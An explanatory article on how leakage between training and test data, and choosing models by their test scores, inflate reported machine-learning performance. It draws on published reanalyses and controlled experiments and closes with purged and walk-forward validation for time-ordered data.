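# How data leakage, early stopping and repeated tuning inflate out-of-sample results, and how to prevent it

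## What a held-out score estimates, and the two ways it becomes too high

Out-of-sample evaluation means judging a predictive model on data that played no part in building or choosing it. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default lets an algorithm learn a rule from some of its past loans and sets the rest aside. It then compares the rule's predictions for the remaining loans with what those borrowers did. The resulting score is a forecast of how well the rule will work on next year's applicants. Such forecasts are often too high. A correctly calculated score can be too high if the test data were not properly separated from the data used to build or choose the model, so the error doesn't require misconduct or a defective model, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*.

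### Fitting and overfitting

Each case in a dataset pairs inputs, called features (a borrower's income, age and past arrears), with an outcome, called the label (repaid or defaulted). A model is a function that predicts the label from the features, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. Fitting, or training, a model means adjusting the parameters until its predictions are close to the known labels. A loss function measures how far off each prediction is. For a numerical forecast, it is often the squared error; for a classification, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

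Training loss is a poor guide to loss on new cases. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, explains why by comparing a straight line with a constant. The line includes the constant as a special case, with slope zero, so the constant can never have a lower training loss, even if the data are pure noise. Choosing by training loss therefore usually selects the most complicated model available. A flexible model fits the lasting patterns in its sample along with accidental ones that do not recur in new data.

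Practitioners call this overfitting. The term is useful but hard to define. One textbook definition is that a model overfits if some other model does worse on the training data but better on new data. The Edinburgh notes object that almost every model ever fitted would meet that definition.

The size of the gap is easier to state. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, derive it for squared error, holding the inputs fixed and assuming noise of variance σ² in the outcomes. With n training cases, the expected error on fresh outcomes exceeds the expected training error by

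(2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is the outcome of training case i and ŷᵢ the model's prediction for it. The covariance measures how closely each prediction follows the very outcome that helped to produce it. For linear regression with p features the expression comes to 2σ²p/n. Ten features and 100 cases give a gap of 0.2σ², and fifty features give a gap as large as the noise variance itself. At the extreme stands a rule that memorises the outcome at every training input and repeats it. Its training error is zero, and its error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is 2σ².

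### The training, validation and test sets

Held-out data serve two purposes, assessment and selection. Sheldon (2014), in *Methodology*, illustrates them with a postal service that uses a classifier to tell a handwritten 4 from a 9 and loses one dollar with every mistake. To budget for next year, the service needs an assessment, which is an estimate of the classifier's error on future mail. Selection means choosing the setting that will make the fewest mistakes, and it only requires comparing the candidates.

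Where data are plentiful, the standard textbook advice, which Sheldon reproduces from Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, is to divide them at random into three parts:

- The training set fits the parameters of each candidate model.
- The validation set guides choices between candidates. These include the hyperparameters, meaning settings that the modeller chooses and training does not fit (the depth of a decision tree, for instance), and also the moment at which training stops.
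- The test set estimates the performance of the finished model, and has no other use. The textbook's advice is to keep it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

A typical split is 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing. Papers often use 80%, 10% and 10%, but according to the Edinburgh notes, there is no real justification for any fixed percentages. A modeller wants as many training cases as possible, with enough validation and test cases to choose a model and measure its performance with tolerable precision.

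Sheldon warns that the field uses the names "validation" and "test" inconsistently. Which set a subset belongs to depends on how the modeller used it. If someone watched the score on a subset to decide when to stop training, that subset is development data, whatever the paper calls it.

When a dataset is too small to set aside that many cases, the usual substitute is cross-validation. It splits the data into K parts called folds (commonly five or ten), scores each fold with a model trained on the other folds, and averages the results.

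### What the test score estimates

A held-out score estimates a model's expected loss on a new case from the setting where it will be used. This expected loss is R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], where f is the model, X the features of a new case, Y its outcome and L the loss, and the expectation is over the distribution of cases in actual use. The modeller cannot observe that whole distribution, so they compute the average loss over M test cases. This average is an unbiased estimate of R(f) if the test cases are random draws from the distribution of use and played no part in building or choosing f. Unbiased means that the estimate may be too high or too low for a particular test set but is right on average.

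An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 80%, a test set of 100 independent cases gives a score with a standard error of four percentage points, so scores of 76% and 84% are both unremarkable. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. One of the two kinds of inflation depends on this noise.

Optimism is the reported score minus the expected score on new data. (For error measures, where lower is better, the sign is reversed.) A single test score can exceed the true value by luck, but an evaluation procedure is optimistic if the excess remains on average when someone repeats the whole procedure on fresh samples. Baygin and colleagues note that the estimate is instead pessimistic when half the data is held out for testing. A model trained on the other half tends to do worse than the final model, which trains on all the data.

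Studies of this problem often use two scores, the AUC and the Sharpe ratio. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains that the AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* describes the historical form of the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

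### When information about held-out cases enters the model

Optimism in a held-out score has two main causes, and an example of each shows the difference.

A hospital's model predicts which patients have pneumonia, and one of its features records whether the patient received antibiotics for pneumonia. The model scores very well on the held-out records but is useless for diagnosing new patients, because that feature is still empty when the prediction is needed.

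An analyst tests twenty trading rules on the same year of prices. None of the rules has any predictive value, but one shows a large profit by luck, and the analyst reports that one.

In the hospital example, the model's inputs include information that belongs to the answer, which is called leakage. The trading rules contain no such information, and each of the twenty scores is fine on its own, but the mistake is to report the highest one.

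In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012) give the most widely used definition of leakage, which is the introduction of information about the target, the quantity to be predicted, "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether a column is legitimate depends on the moment of prediction, the population and the intended use, so a list of forbidden variables is not enough to identify leakage. For example, a record of antibiotics leaks the answer to a model that predicts a diagnosis of pneumonia, but it is a legitimate input to a model that predicts, a day after treatment began, how long the patient will stay.

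Illegitimate information can arrive in a feature, as in the hospital, or through the training examples. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, takes this division to be the core of the 2012 scheme. The examples are the less obvious route, since every column may be innocent. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which held-out rows can affect a model:

- A preparatory step uses the features of the held-out cases but not their labels. A modeller who rescales every column by its mean and standard deviation, and computes these over the whole dataset, does this.
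- A preparatory step uses the held-out labels as well. This happens when a modeller picks the features that correlate best with the outcome across all rows, and splits the data afterwards.
- Held-out cases, or exact copies of them, sit in the training set.

Kaufman and colleagues recommend what they call a learn-predict separation to prevent all of these. The 2026 paper gives a similar rule, that every learned step, including preparation, should be built from the training rows alone and then applied to the test rows without being updated. Preparation can be treated as part of the model. If a model subtracts the mean income from each borrower's income, that mean is one of its parameters, so it has to come from the training set and stay the same for every later applicant.

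How much a leak adds to a score is hard to observe directly, because the true expected score on real data is unknown. Researchers instead run a correct and a leaky version of the same pipeline and subtract the correct version's score from the leaky one's. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* calls this difference in held-out AUC "evaluation inflation". It is close to optimism but not identical. Roth, who makes the same kind of comparison, points out that the correct version's score may also be optimistic, for example if it is the best of several candidates' scores, and the subtraction leaves that optimism out.

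### When the reported score is the best of several

Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and noise in a small validation set gives each a score of either 78% or 82%, independently and with equal probability. Each score is unbiased, but the modeller keeps the model with the higher score and reports that score. The higher score is 82% three times in four and 78% otherwise, so the reported score averages 81%. Selecting the higher score therefore makes the estimate one percentage point too high on average, even though neither model was fitted to the held-out data.

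An estimate that is unbiased at every fixed setting becomes optimistic at the setting picked because its estimate looked best (Tibshirani and Wasserman), since luck helped that setting get picked and is included in its score. This bias grows with more candidates and more noise, and *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) works out how large it can get.

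This is why a validation score stops being out-of-sample once it has guided a choice. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech say that if an estimate affects which model the modeller picks, the data behind it are a validation set, not a test set, and the estimate has an optimistic bias. The choice itself may still be good, because if one of the two models really were better, the validation scores would tend to favour it. But the winning score is, on average, too high as a forecast. The chosen model in the example would average 80% if it were scored once on an untouched test set.

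A test set can be damaged in the same way. The Edinburgh notes describe a familiar case in which a modeller follows good practice throughout but gets a disappointing final score. The modeller then notices something that should have been done differently, changes it and tries again, and reverts a change that made the score worse. No single step looks harmful, but Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, describes the result as a test set that has become an implicit part of training.

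Lones and Roth both count this as leakage, and Roth calls it "selection leakage". That usage is defensible because the test outcomes influenced which model was chosen, but the two causes are worth separating because their remedies differ. Testing on fresh cases from the same source will show whether the chosen model scored well by luck, but it won't reveal the problem with the antibiotics column, because new records from the same archive would have that column filled in too.

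### Why order in time matters

Both the argument that a test score is unbiased and ordinary cross-validation rely on independent draws from a single distribution. Sequential data usually violate this assumption in two ways.

Neighbouring observations resemble each other. If a random split puts Tuesday's temperature in the test set and Monday's and Wednesday's in the training set, a model can score well by interpolating between them. That won't work in use, because Wednesday's temperature won't be known yet. Observations can also overlap. If a share's five-day return is computed every day, each figure has four of its five days in common with the next, so a training set that contains one contains most of the data behind the other.

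When rows resemble one another, a dataset also holds less evidence than its row count suggests. For rows that come in clusters, Baygin and colleagues approximate the number of independent observations as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of rows, m the average number in a cluster and ρ the correlation within clusters. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings, twenty from each of thirty people, are worth about 48 independent observations if the correlation is 0.6. Repeating the random split many times does not help, because related rows end up in both the training and test sets every time. The average score becomes stable, but it measures how well the model predicts for people already in the training data, which is easier than predicting for new people.

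A score that was accurate for last year's cases may also be too high for next year's if, for example, interest rates or customers change, or a hospital buys a new scanner. Careful handling of the old data can't eliminate this risk. A random split hides it, because the training set includes cases from every period, including the one being tested. With a time series, modellers usually take the validation set from after the training period and the test set from after the validation period. They expect the test score to be lower than the validation score, and the drop gives them some idea of how quickly the model's performance declines.

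Leakage from the future into the past is called look-ahead bias. It arises, for example, when standard cross-validation is applied to a time series, because all but one of the folds are then tested on a model trained on later data. Lones describes a subtler case, in which a modeller rescales a rising series to run from 0 to 1 before setting aside the last stretch for testing. The training values then stop well short of 1, and a model could learn from this that the series will rise.

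## How common these mistakes are, and how much each one adds

Some researchers read published papers, and occasionally rerun the code, to count how many contain these errors. Others run controlled experiments that compare leaky pipelines with correct ones. The counts show that leakage is common but rarely show how much it inflates results. The experiments measure the inflation, but the errors they test may be milder than those in published work.

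### Leakage in published research

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives the broadest count of papers with leakage. It compiles 22 reviews in which researchers looked for errors in their own field's prediction studies. The reviews found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, including radiology, genomics and computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan have since kept a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which by May 2024 had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews.

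These totals are not rates, because many of the reviews list only the faulty papers. However, for 20 of the 41 reviews, the list also gives the number of papers examined. Across those 20 reviews, 560 of 1,014 papers were faulty, or 55%. The share ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging. One review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 560 faulty papers, and without it the overall share is 48%.

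The rate across all of science could be lower, since people tend to review a field when they suspect a problem. It could also be higher. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, and because fields use different names for the same error, which makes reviews hard to find.

The count also depends on how leakage is defined. Their eight types include duplicated rows and features that give away the outcome, but also having no test set at all, which appears in 14 of the 41 entries. Another type is testing on an unrepresentative sample, which earlier writers did not treat as leakage. For example, a study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to classify. Judgements about individual papers have also changed. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*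 (2022), counted 329 papers, including all 62 in a review of models that detect Covid-19 from chest scans. The running list counts 16 of those 62. A paper is listed because its evidence falls short, but its conclusion may still be correct.

### The civil-war studies

To find out whether leakage had changed any conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed in detail the research on predicting civil war from features such as national income and form of government. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature one weight. Several recent papers claimed that more complex models, such as random forests, did far better. Random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees.

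Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers published between 2016 and May 2021 and selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used a held-out test set and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, all published in leading political science journals. These four were the only ones of the 12 to claim that complex models outperformed simpler ones.

Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) tested their models on data with over 95% of the values missing. For 70 of the 90 features, the test set had no values. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the other columns, and ran it on the training and test rows together, with the outcome column included. The program therefore used the test labels, war or peace, to fill in the test features. The filled-in values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range, which a random forest can pick out but a logistic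 regression cannot.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in. Aaron Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake by including features that recorded whether a civil war had begun or was under way.

The table shows the best score of each kind of model, as Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced it with the leak and then without.

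| Study and measure | Complex model, with leak | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, with leak | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, AUC | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang, AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

The advantage of the complex models shrinks to a hundredth or less, or reverses. In the last study, a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before has an accuracy of 0.975, about the same as the corrected models.

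The test set of Muchlinski and colleagues contains 19 outbreaks of war, far too few to separate 0.64 from 0.68, so these scores do not show that logistic regression is better. Kapoor and Narayanan also do not defend the use of test data with so many gaps. For another of the 12 papers, whose test data contained 11 outbreaks, they calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 around a reported AUC of 0.85. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty.

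No one could have found the errors in the four papers without the code and data. Few papers share enough material for this kind of correction. The alternative is to leave out suspect papers, as *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) did in a meta-analysis of models that predict whether a treatment for depression will work. It found signs of leakage in 20 of the brain-scan studies (45%) and five of the studies based on clinical data (38%). In these studies, the researchers had chosen variables that differed between patients who improved and patients who did not, then tested a model on the same patients.

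The meta-analysis measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive prediction for patients who improve divided by the odds for those who don't. Excluding the suspect studies lowers this ratio from about 12.6 to 7.5 for brain scans and from about 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data. Brain scans still perform better than clinical data, but the difference is smaller and less certain (p = 0.04).

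Near-perfect accuracy also tends to go with weaker methods in other medical fields, as *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* found in a review of 44 studies. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* reports that autism studies combining questionnaire data with brain scans claim accuracies of 95 to 100%, while the best entries in a blind competition reached an AUC of about 0.80 on private test data and 0.72 at a hospital site added later. These comparisons make leakage plausible but don't measure it, because the studies also differ in other ways. The autism results use different inputs and metrics, and a questionnaire about symptoms may nearly amount to the diagnosis.

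### Experiments that add one error at a time

An experiment that changes a single step avoids this problem. Roth ran 29 experiments on 2,047 public datasets, all with a yes-or-no outcome. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. In the basic design, a correct and a leaky pipeline use the same data, the same five folds and the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Roth also compared pairs of correct pipelines that differed only in their seeds, and therefore treats differences below 0.003 AUC as possibly due to chance. Roth used half of the datasets to form hypotheses and the other half to confirm them, and the main effects were almost the same size in both.

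In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Ankit Sharma made 600 paired comparisons, covering five kinds of leak, three types of model and five random splits of each of eight datasets, two of them synthetic. For two of the leaks, Sharma also added uninformative columns that leakage could make look predictive. For feature selection, Sharma added 150 or more columns of random noise. For target encoding, Sharma added a category column unrelated to the outcome. Target encoding replaces each category (a postcode, say) with the average outcome of its rows.

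The table gives the average rise in AUC. Sharma reports the results in percentage points, so 2.42 points appears here as 0.024.

| Error | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features with all rows | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all rows | not tested | −0.001 |
| Selecting features with all labels | +0.001, or +0.018 with many features | +0.019 |
| Target encoding with all labels | +0.021 | +0.024 |
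| Copies of test rows in the training set | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
| Stopping training by the test score | +0.008 | not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations | +0.040 | not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | +0.045, or +0.016 in a second experiment | not tested |

Scaling the data before splitting it, the error that textbooks warn about most, does not measurably raise the score in either study. Steps that use held-out labels or rows do raise it. In Roth's data, picking the best configuration or the best seed raised the score in 92% of datasets, and stopping training based on the test score raised it in 76%.

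The two studies' results agree well where they overlap, though partly by luck. Sharma's average for target encoding comes from eight datasets and has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.9 points. One dataset, on extramarital affairs, gained 9.8 points, and without it the average would be about 1.4 points.

How much filling in missing values from all rows inflates results depends on how many values are missing and how they are filled in. Sharma removed 20% of the values, replaced them with column medians, which contain no information about the outcome, and found no inflation. In the civil-war study by Muchlinski and colleagues, the same step helped to raise an AUC from 0.64 to 0.95. Nearly all of their test values were missing, and the program that filled them in had access to the labels.

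These figures also can't be added when a pipeline has several faults. Roth combined global scaling, feature selection with all labels, duplicated test rows and tuning on the test set. In the median dataset, the combined inflation was 3% of the sum of the separate effects.

### How the effect varies with the model and the data

Duplicated rows inflate test scores most when a model can memorise individual cases. An unrestricted decision tree can fit every training row exactly. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar training rows, which include the exact copy of a duplicated test row. Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training set, which raised the AUC by 2.6 points for random forests, 1.4 for nearest neighbours and 0.7 for logistic regression.

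Roth compared six types of model by dividing the average inflation by its standard deviation across datasets. At 10% duplication, this ratio was:

- 0.37 for naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class
- 0.44 for logistic regression
- 0.78 for XGBoost, a method that builds trees in sequence and limits their depth by default
- 0.90 for random forests
- 1.01 for nearest neighbours
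- 1.11 for single decision trees.

Small gaps in this ranking mean little, because the ratio depends on how consistent the inflation is as well as how large, and because Roth did not run all six models on the same datasets. The difference between the two ends of the ranking is clearer. AUC was inflated by 0.011 more for decision trees than for logistic regression at 5% duplication, and by 0.064 more at 30%.

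Feature selection shows the opposite pattern in Sharma's data. It added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbours but only 0.7 for random forests, perhaps because a forest can already ignore many useless columns. The effect also depends on the number of features. In Roth's data it was negligible on ordinary tables, but averaged +0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, and reached +0.10 on some of them. Inflation from target encoding depends mainly on the size of each category. Sharma found 5.9 points with about two rows per category and 0.6 with fifty.

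Small samples make most leaks worse. Roth repeated four of the experiments on subsamples of different sizes drawn from the larger datasets. One experiment tested oversampling, which balances the classes by copying rows from the rarer class. If a modeller does this before splitting the data, copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets.

| Rows | Scaling | Best configuration | Best of ten seeds | Oversampling |
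|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 500 | 0.000 | +0.049 | +0.060 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | not measured |

Leakage can also raise a score more when the score without it is low. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three traits from brain scans and measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values. In one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people, a pipeline without leakage could not predict attention problems (a correlation of 0.01). Selecting features using all participants raised the correlation to 0.48, high enough to pass for a real finding. For age, which the scans predict well, the same error added only 0.03 to a correlation of 0.80.

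Leakage can also lower a score. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used all participants together to remove the influence of background variables, the correlations fell by 0.02 to 0.09. A modest score therefore does not prove that a pipeline is free of leakage.

The usual error bars offer little protection against inflated results. Roth calculated 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation by dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of five, then compared them with the AUC on a separate half of the data. Only 55% of the intervals contained that AUC. The models trained for different folds share most of their training data, so the fold scores are not independent and the formula understates the uncertainty. Without the division by the square root of five, coverage rose to about 87%.

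### Problems with the figures for selection

Roth's +0.040 for reporting the best configuration overstates the inflation. The leaky pipeline picks the best of ten configurations by test score, while the clean one picks a configuration at random. Some configurations are better than others, so the best of ten would usually beat a random one on fresh data too. To isolate the optimism, one would score the chosen configuration again on untouched data and subtract that score from its original test score.

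Roth acknowledges the problem and uses the seed experiment to estimate how much of the effect is luck, since models that differ only in their seed should be equally good on average. By this estimate, luck accounts for 88% of the effect at 2,000 rows but only 10% at 10,000, so most of the +0.039 that remains at 10,000 rows would be a real difference between models.

That calculation needs a reliable estimate of how much picking the best seed adds, but Roth reports two different ones. One experiment gives +0.045 for the best of ten seeds. The other gives +0.016 for random forests, rising to +0.026 for the best of a hundred, and zero for logistic regression, which reaches the same solution whatever the seed. Roth gives both figures for datasets of typical size and does not reconcile them. If +0.016 is the better measure of luck, then luck explains about 40% of the +0.040 and real differences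 explain most of it.

In the experiment on configurations, the leaky pipeline scored 0.021 lower than the other pipeline when it had only one configuration to choose from. Both were then picking at random and should have scored the same on average. Roth attributes the gap to noise, but noise should largely cancel over 2,047 datasets, and the leaky score was higher in only 20% of them. A systematic difference in how the two pipelines computed their scores seems more likely. Such a difference could also affect the result for ten configurations, in which case selection would add more than +0.040 relative to the one-configuration result.

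The claim that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows is also uncertain. Roth says this inflation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, so +0.059 at 2,000 rows would fall to about +0.037 at 5,000, but the measured figure was +0.007. The collection of datasets also changed at that point, from 239 to 152 larger ones, which may explain part of the drop.

The direction of the effect holds despite these objections. Choosing by the test score inflates results on a few thousand rows, probably by one to several hundredths of AUC, and by more on smaller samples. The evidence doesn't show whether it does more harm than duplicated rows or target encoding.

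### Data with an order in time

Both studies mostly shuffle their rows before splitting them, so errors involving time affect the correct and leaky pipelines alike and cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Roth ran a separate experiment to look for these errors, comparing random splits with walk-forward evaluation, which repeatedly trains on the past and tests on the next period. Walk-forward models train on less data in the early rounds, so Roth also ran a shuffled version with training sets of the same sizes.

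On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, shuffling raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. The effect was close to zero (−0.006) on 92 datasets of currency prices, which Roth included as a control because past prices should barely help predict future ones. The 0.023 average is fragile because only 8 of the 14 datasets showed any inflation, and the largest effect, +0.12 for credit card fraud, came from a subsample of 20,000 rows. On the full 284,000 rows, that effect was +0.013.

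Roth warns that errors in building features from time series can do much more damage, but the experiment did not test for them. In the civil-war studies, shuffling also appears to have hidden how much worse a complex model does on later years. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leak from Wang's data, the best complex model still scored 0.82 in shuffled cross-validation. When they trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, it scored 0.77, and the best logistic regression scored 0.80.

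### What to check first

Some checks come first whatever the data. If the score is surprisingly high, the first suspect is a feature that records the outcome or follows from it, as in the study by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen. Neither Roth nor Sharma measured this error, so its absence from their rankings says nothing about its importance. After that, the order depends on the data:

- In an ordinary table of a few thousand unrelated rows, ask how many models, settings and seeds the modeller tried, and which data decided between them. Then look for duplicated rows, especially if the model is a tree, a forest or a nearest-neighbour method. Scaling can wait.
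- With many features and few rows, as in genetics or brain imaging, check first whether feature selection used the test labels.
- If there are categories with only a few rows each, check how the modeller computed any target encoding.
- If one class is rare, check whether the modeller oversampled it before splitting the data. If many values are missing, check whether the method that filled them in had access to the outcome.
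- If there are several records per person, make sure that nobody appears in both the training and test sets. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that repeating 20% of participants raised correlations by as much as 0.29.
- If the rows have an order in time, check the dates of the split before anything else, and then the date on which each feature's value became known. The rankings from shuffled data don't apply here.

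## Splitting data that is ordered in time

With dated records, the safe order is to fix the moment of prediction and the horizon, then choose the dates that separate training from testing, and only then build the examples. The moment of prediction is when the model must produce its output, such as after the close of trading, and the horizon is how far ahead the outcome lies. In Roth's experiment, shuffling dated rows raised the AUC by only 0.023 on average, but the inflation can be far greater when the outcomes of neighbouring rows overlap.

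### Which training rows have to go

Suppose a model predicts a share's return over the next 20 trading days. Each row contains the features known at one day's close, and its label is the return from that close to the close 20 trading days later. The test period starts on day 1,001.

A plain cut by date would put rows 1 to 1,000 in the training set. But the labels of rows 981 to 1,000 depend on prices 20 days later, on days 1,001 to 1,020, which someone fitting the model at the end of day 1,000 could not know. Those 20 rows must be removed, which leaves rows 1 to 980. Dropping training rows because their outcomes run into the test period is called purging.

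The general rule in Li (2026), *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, is that a model predicting at time t may train on row s only if s + H ≤ t, where H is the horizon. Taken literally, this allows row 981 back into the training set if the first prediction comes after the close on day 1,001, because the row's label is known by then. Published work differs on whether to remove this row. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) removes H rows before each test period, while *KellyBoost* (2026), which describes a portfolio-building method, removes H − 1. The one-row difference rarely matters, but ignoring the horizon altogether does.

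Although training outcomes must not extend into the test period, test inputs can use data from any earlier date. For example, one feature on day 1,001 might be the average price over the past 60 days, nearly all of which belong to the training period. This is legitimate because anyone using the model on day 1,001 would have those prices. Removing them from the test inputs would make the test harder than real use.

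Overlapping look-back windows are harmless by themselves in a test that only moves forward, although *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) lists them among the causes of overly optimistic results in trading tests. The paper's warning about state that a strategy carries from training into the test period is better founded. If a simulated strategy enters the test period with a position it opened during training, part of the test profit comes from a decision made on training data.

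### Windows built before the split

Many forecasting models take a window of recent values as input, so each day appears in several examples. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured the effect of building these windows before splitting the data. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, on 1,462 days of weather records to predict the mean temperature one to three days ahead. In the leaky version, they cut the whole series into windows, then divided these between training and testing. In the clean version, they divided the days first and built windows within each part.

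Their measure is

(RMSE of clean version − RMSE of leaky version) / RMSE of clean version,

where RMSE is the root mean squared error, in degrees. A positive value is the share by which the leaky version understates the error. The paper's abstract describes it as an increase in error caused by leakage, but the formula and the results show a decrease.

| Days ahead | Input window | One split, 80/20 | One split, 70/10/20 | 10-fold cross-validation |
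|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 7 days | 2.3% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 10 days | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 10 days | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 10 days | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

The simple splits did so well because each window's inputs come before its outcome. When all the training windows come before all the test windows, the first test windows contain some training days, which is legitimate, but no training window contains a temperature that the model will later have to predict. In 10-fold cross-validation, most test folds also have training data after them, and the training windows just after a fold contain temperatures that the model is tested on.

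Even so, 20% looks too large to attribute to those windows. A fold has about 146 days, so only a dozen or so of the roughly 1,300 training windows would reach back into it. The clean version also differs in other ways. For instance, it can't predict the first days of each test fold, because they have no history inside the fold. With ten-day windows, the leaky 10-fold error was lower for forecasts two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), which suggests that something besides leakage varied between the runs. The 20.5% is best read as the largest effect in one small study.

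Albelali and Ahmed recommend splitting the data before building windows. This is sound advice for training windows, but test windows can safely use data from the days before the split, provided that the test period comes after all the training data.

### Moving forward through time

The simplest design is a single chronological split, which trains on the early data and tests on the last block. It closely matches real use and requires training only one model, but the score reflects one period, which might fall in an unusually calm market or a recession.

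Walk-forward evaluation repeats the split into training and test periods, each time adding the period just tested to the training data and testing on the next one. An expanding window keeps all earlier rows, so the model has more data to train on. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest rows as new ones come in, which can remove data from conditions that no longer apply.

*Information Flow and Market Risk* uses both expanding and rolling windows on daily stock data. It reserves the first 252 rows, about a year of trading, for choosing settings. After a purge, it uses another 63 rows to calibrate how it combines its models. The remaining rows form five consecutive test blocks. Before each block, the expanding version refits the model on all earlier rows except those purged, and the rolling version uses only the most recent 252 of those rows. Within a block, the inputs update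 daily but the parameters stay fixed. Each test block needs a purge before it but no gap after it, because the model tested on a block is never trained on later rows.

A validation period between training and testing makes the training data older by the time the test begins. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026), a study of models that manage the risk of stock-index options, uses one year to choose the model, trains on everything before that year, and tests on the year after it. The newest training data are therefore a year old when the test begins.

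Each example in that study is a 21-day episode. Episodes may overlap in training, but the study filters the validation and test sets so that their 21-day windows never partly overlap. If test windows overlapped, one bad week would count several times, which would make the average score look more precise than it is but would not raise it.

Walk-forward scores tend to understate the final model's performance on stable data, since the early models train on far fewer rows than the final model will. Li points out that this also biases comparisons towards simple models, because complex ones usually gain more from extra data. Li suggests reporting each block's score next to the size of its training set, so that readers can see whether performance is still improving with more data.

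### Training on both sides of the test period

Walk-forward evaluation never tests a model on the earliest data. Purged k-fold cross-validation does, by splitting the series into consecutive blocks and testing a model on each block after training it on the others, including later ones. This requires gaps between the training and test data on both sides of the test block.

Suppose the test block in the 20-day example runs from day 1,001 to day 1,250. The modeller drops rows 981 to 1,000, as before. The label of row 1,250 runs to day 1,270, so the modeller also drops rows 1,251 to 1,270, whose own labels begin in that period.

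The modeller then leaves a further gap, called an embargo, between the test block and the training data that follow it. Without this gap, the inputs of later training rows can include data from the test period. A 60-day average on day 1,280, for example, still contains test-period prices. Market conditions such as high volatility also persist for a while, so rows shortly after the test block resemble those inside it.

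The embargo has no standard length. *KellyBoost* uses 60 rows. Li advises making every gap equal to the horizon plus two or three times the half-life of the autocorrelation, which is the time it takes for the correlation between observations to fall by half.

Karpman, Basu and Easley (2022), in *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data*, drop five trading days on each side of the test block. They use one financial firm's trades to predict, among other things, whether another's volatility will rise. Their inputs cover slightly more than the previous four trading days, and their outcomes cover an equal period ahead. A five-day gap is therefore long enough before the test block, but complete separation after it would require more than eight days. They also acknowledge that purged cross-validation sometimes tests a model on data from before its training period, which no practitioner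 would do. For some analyses, they use a single chronological split instead.

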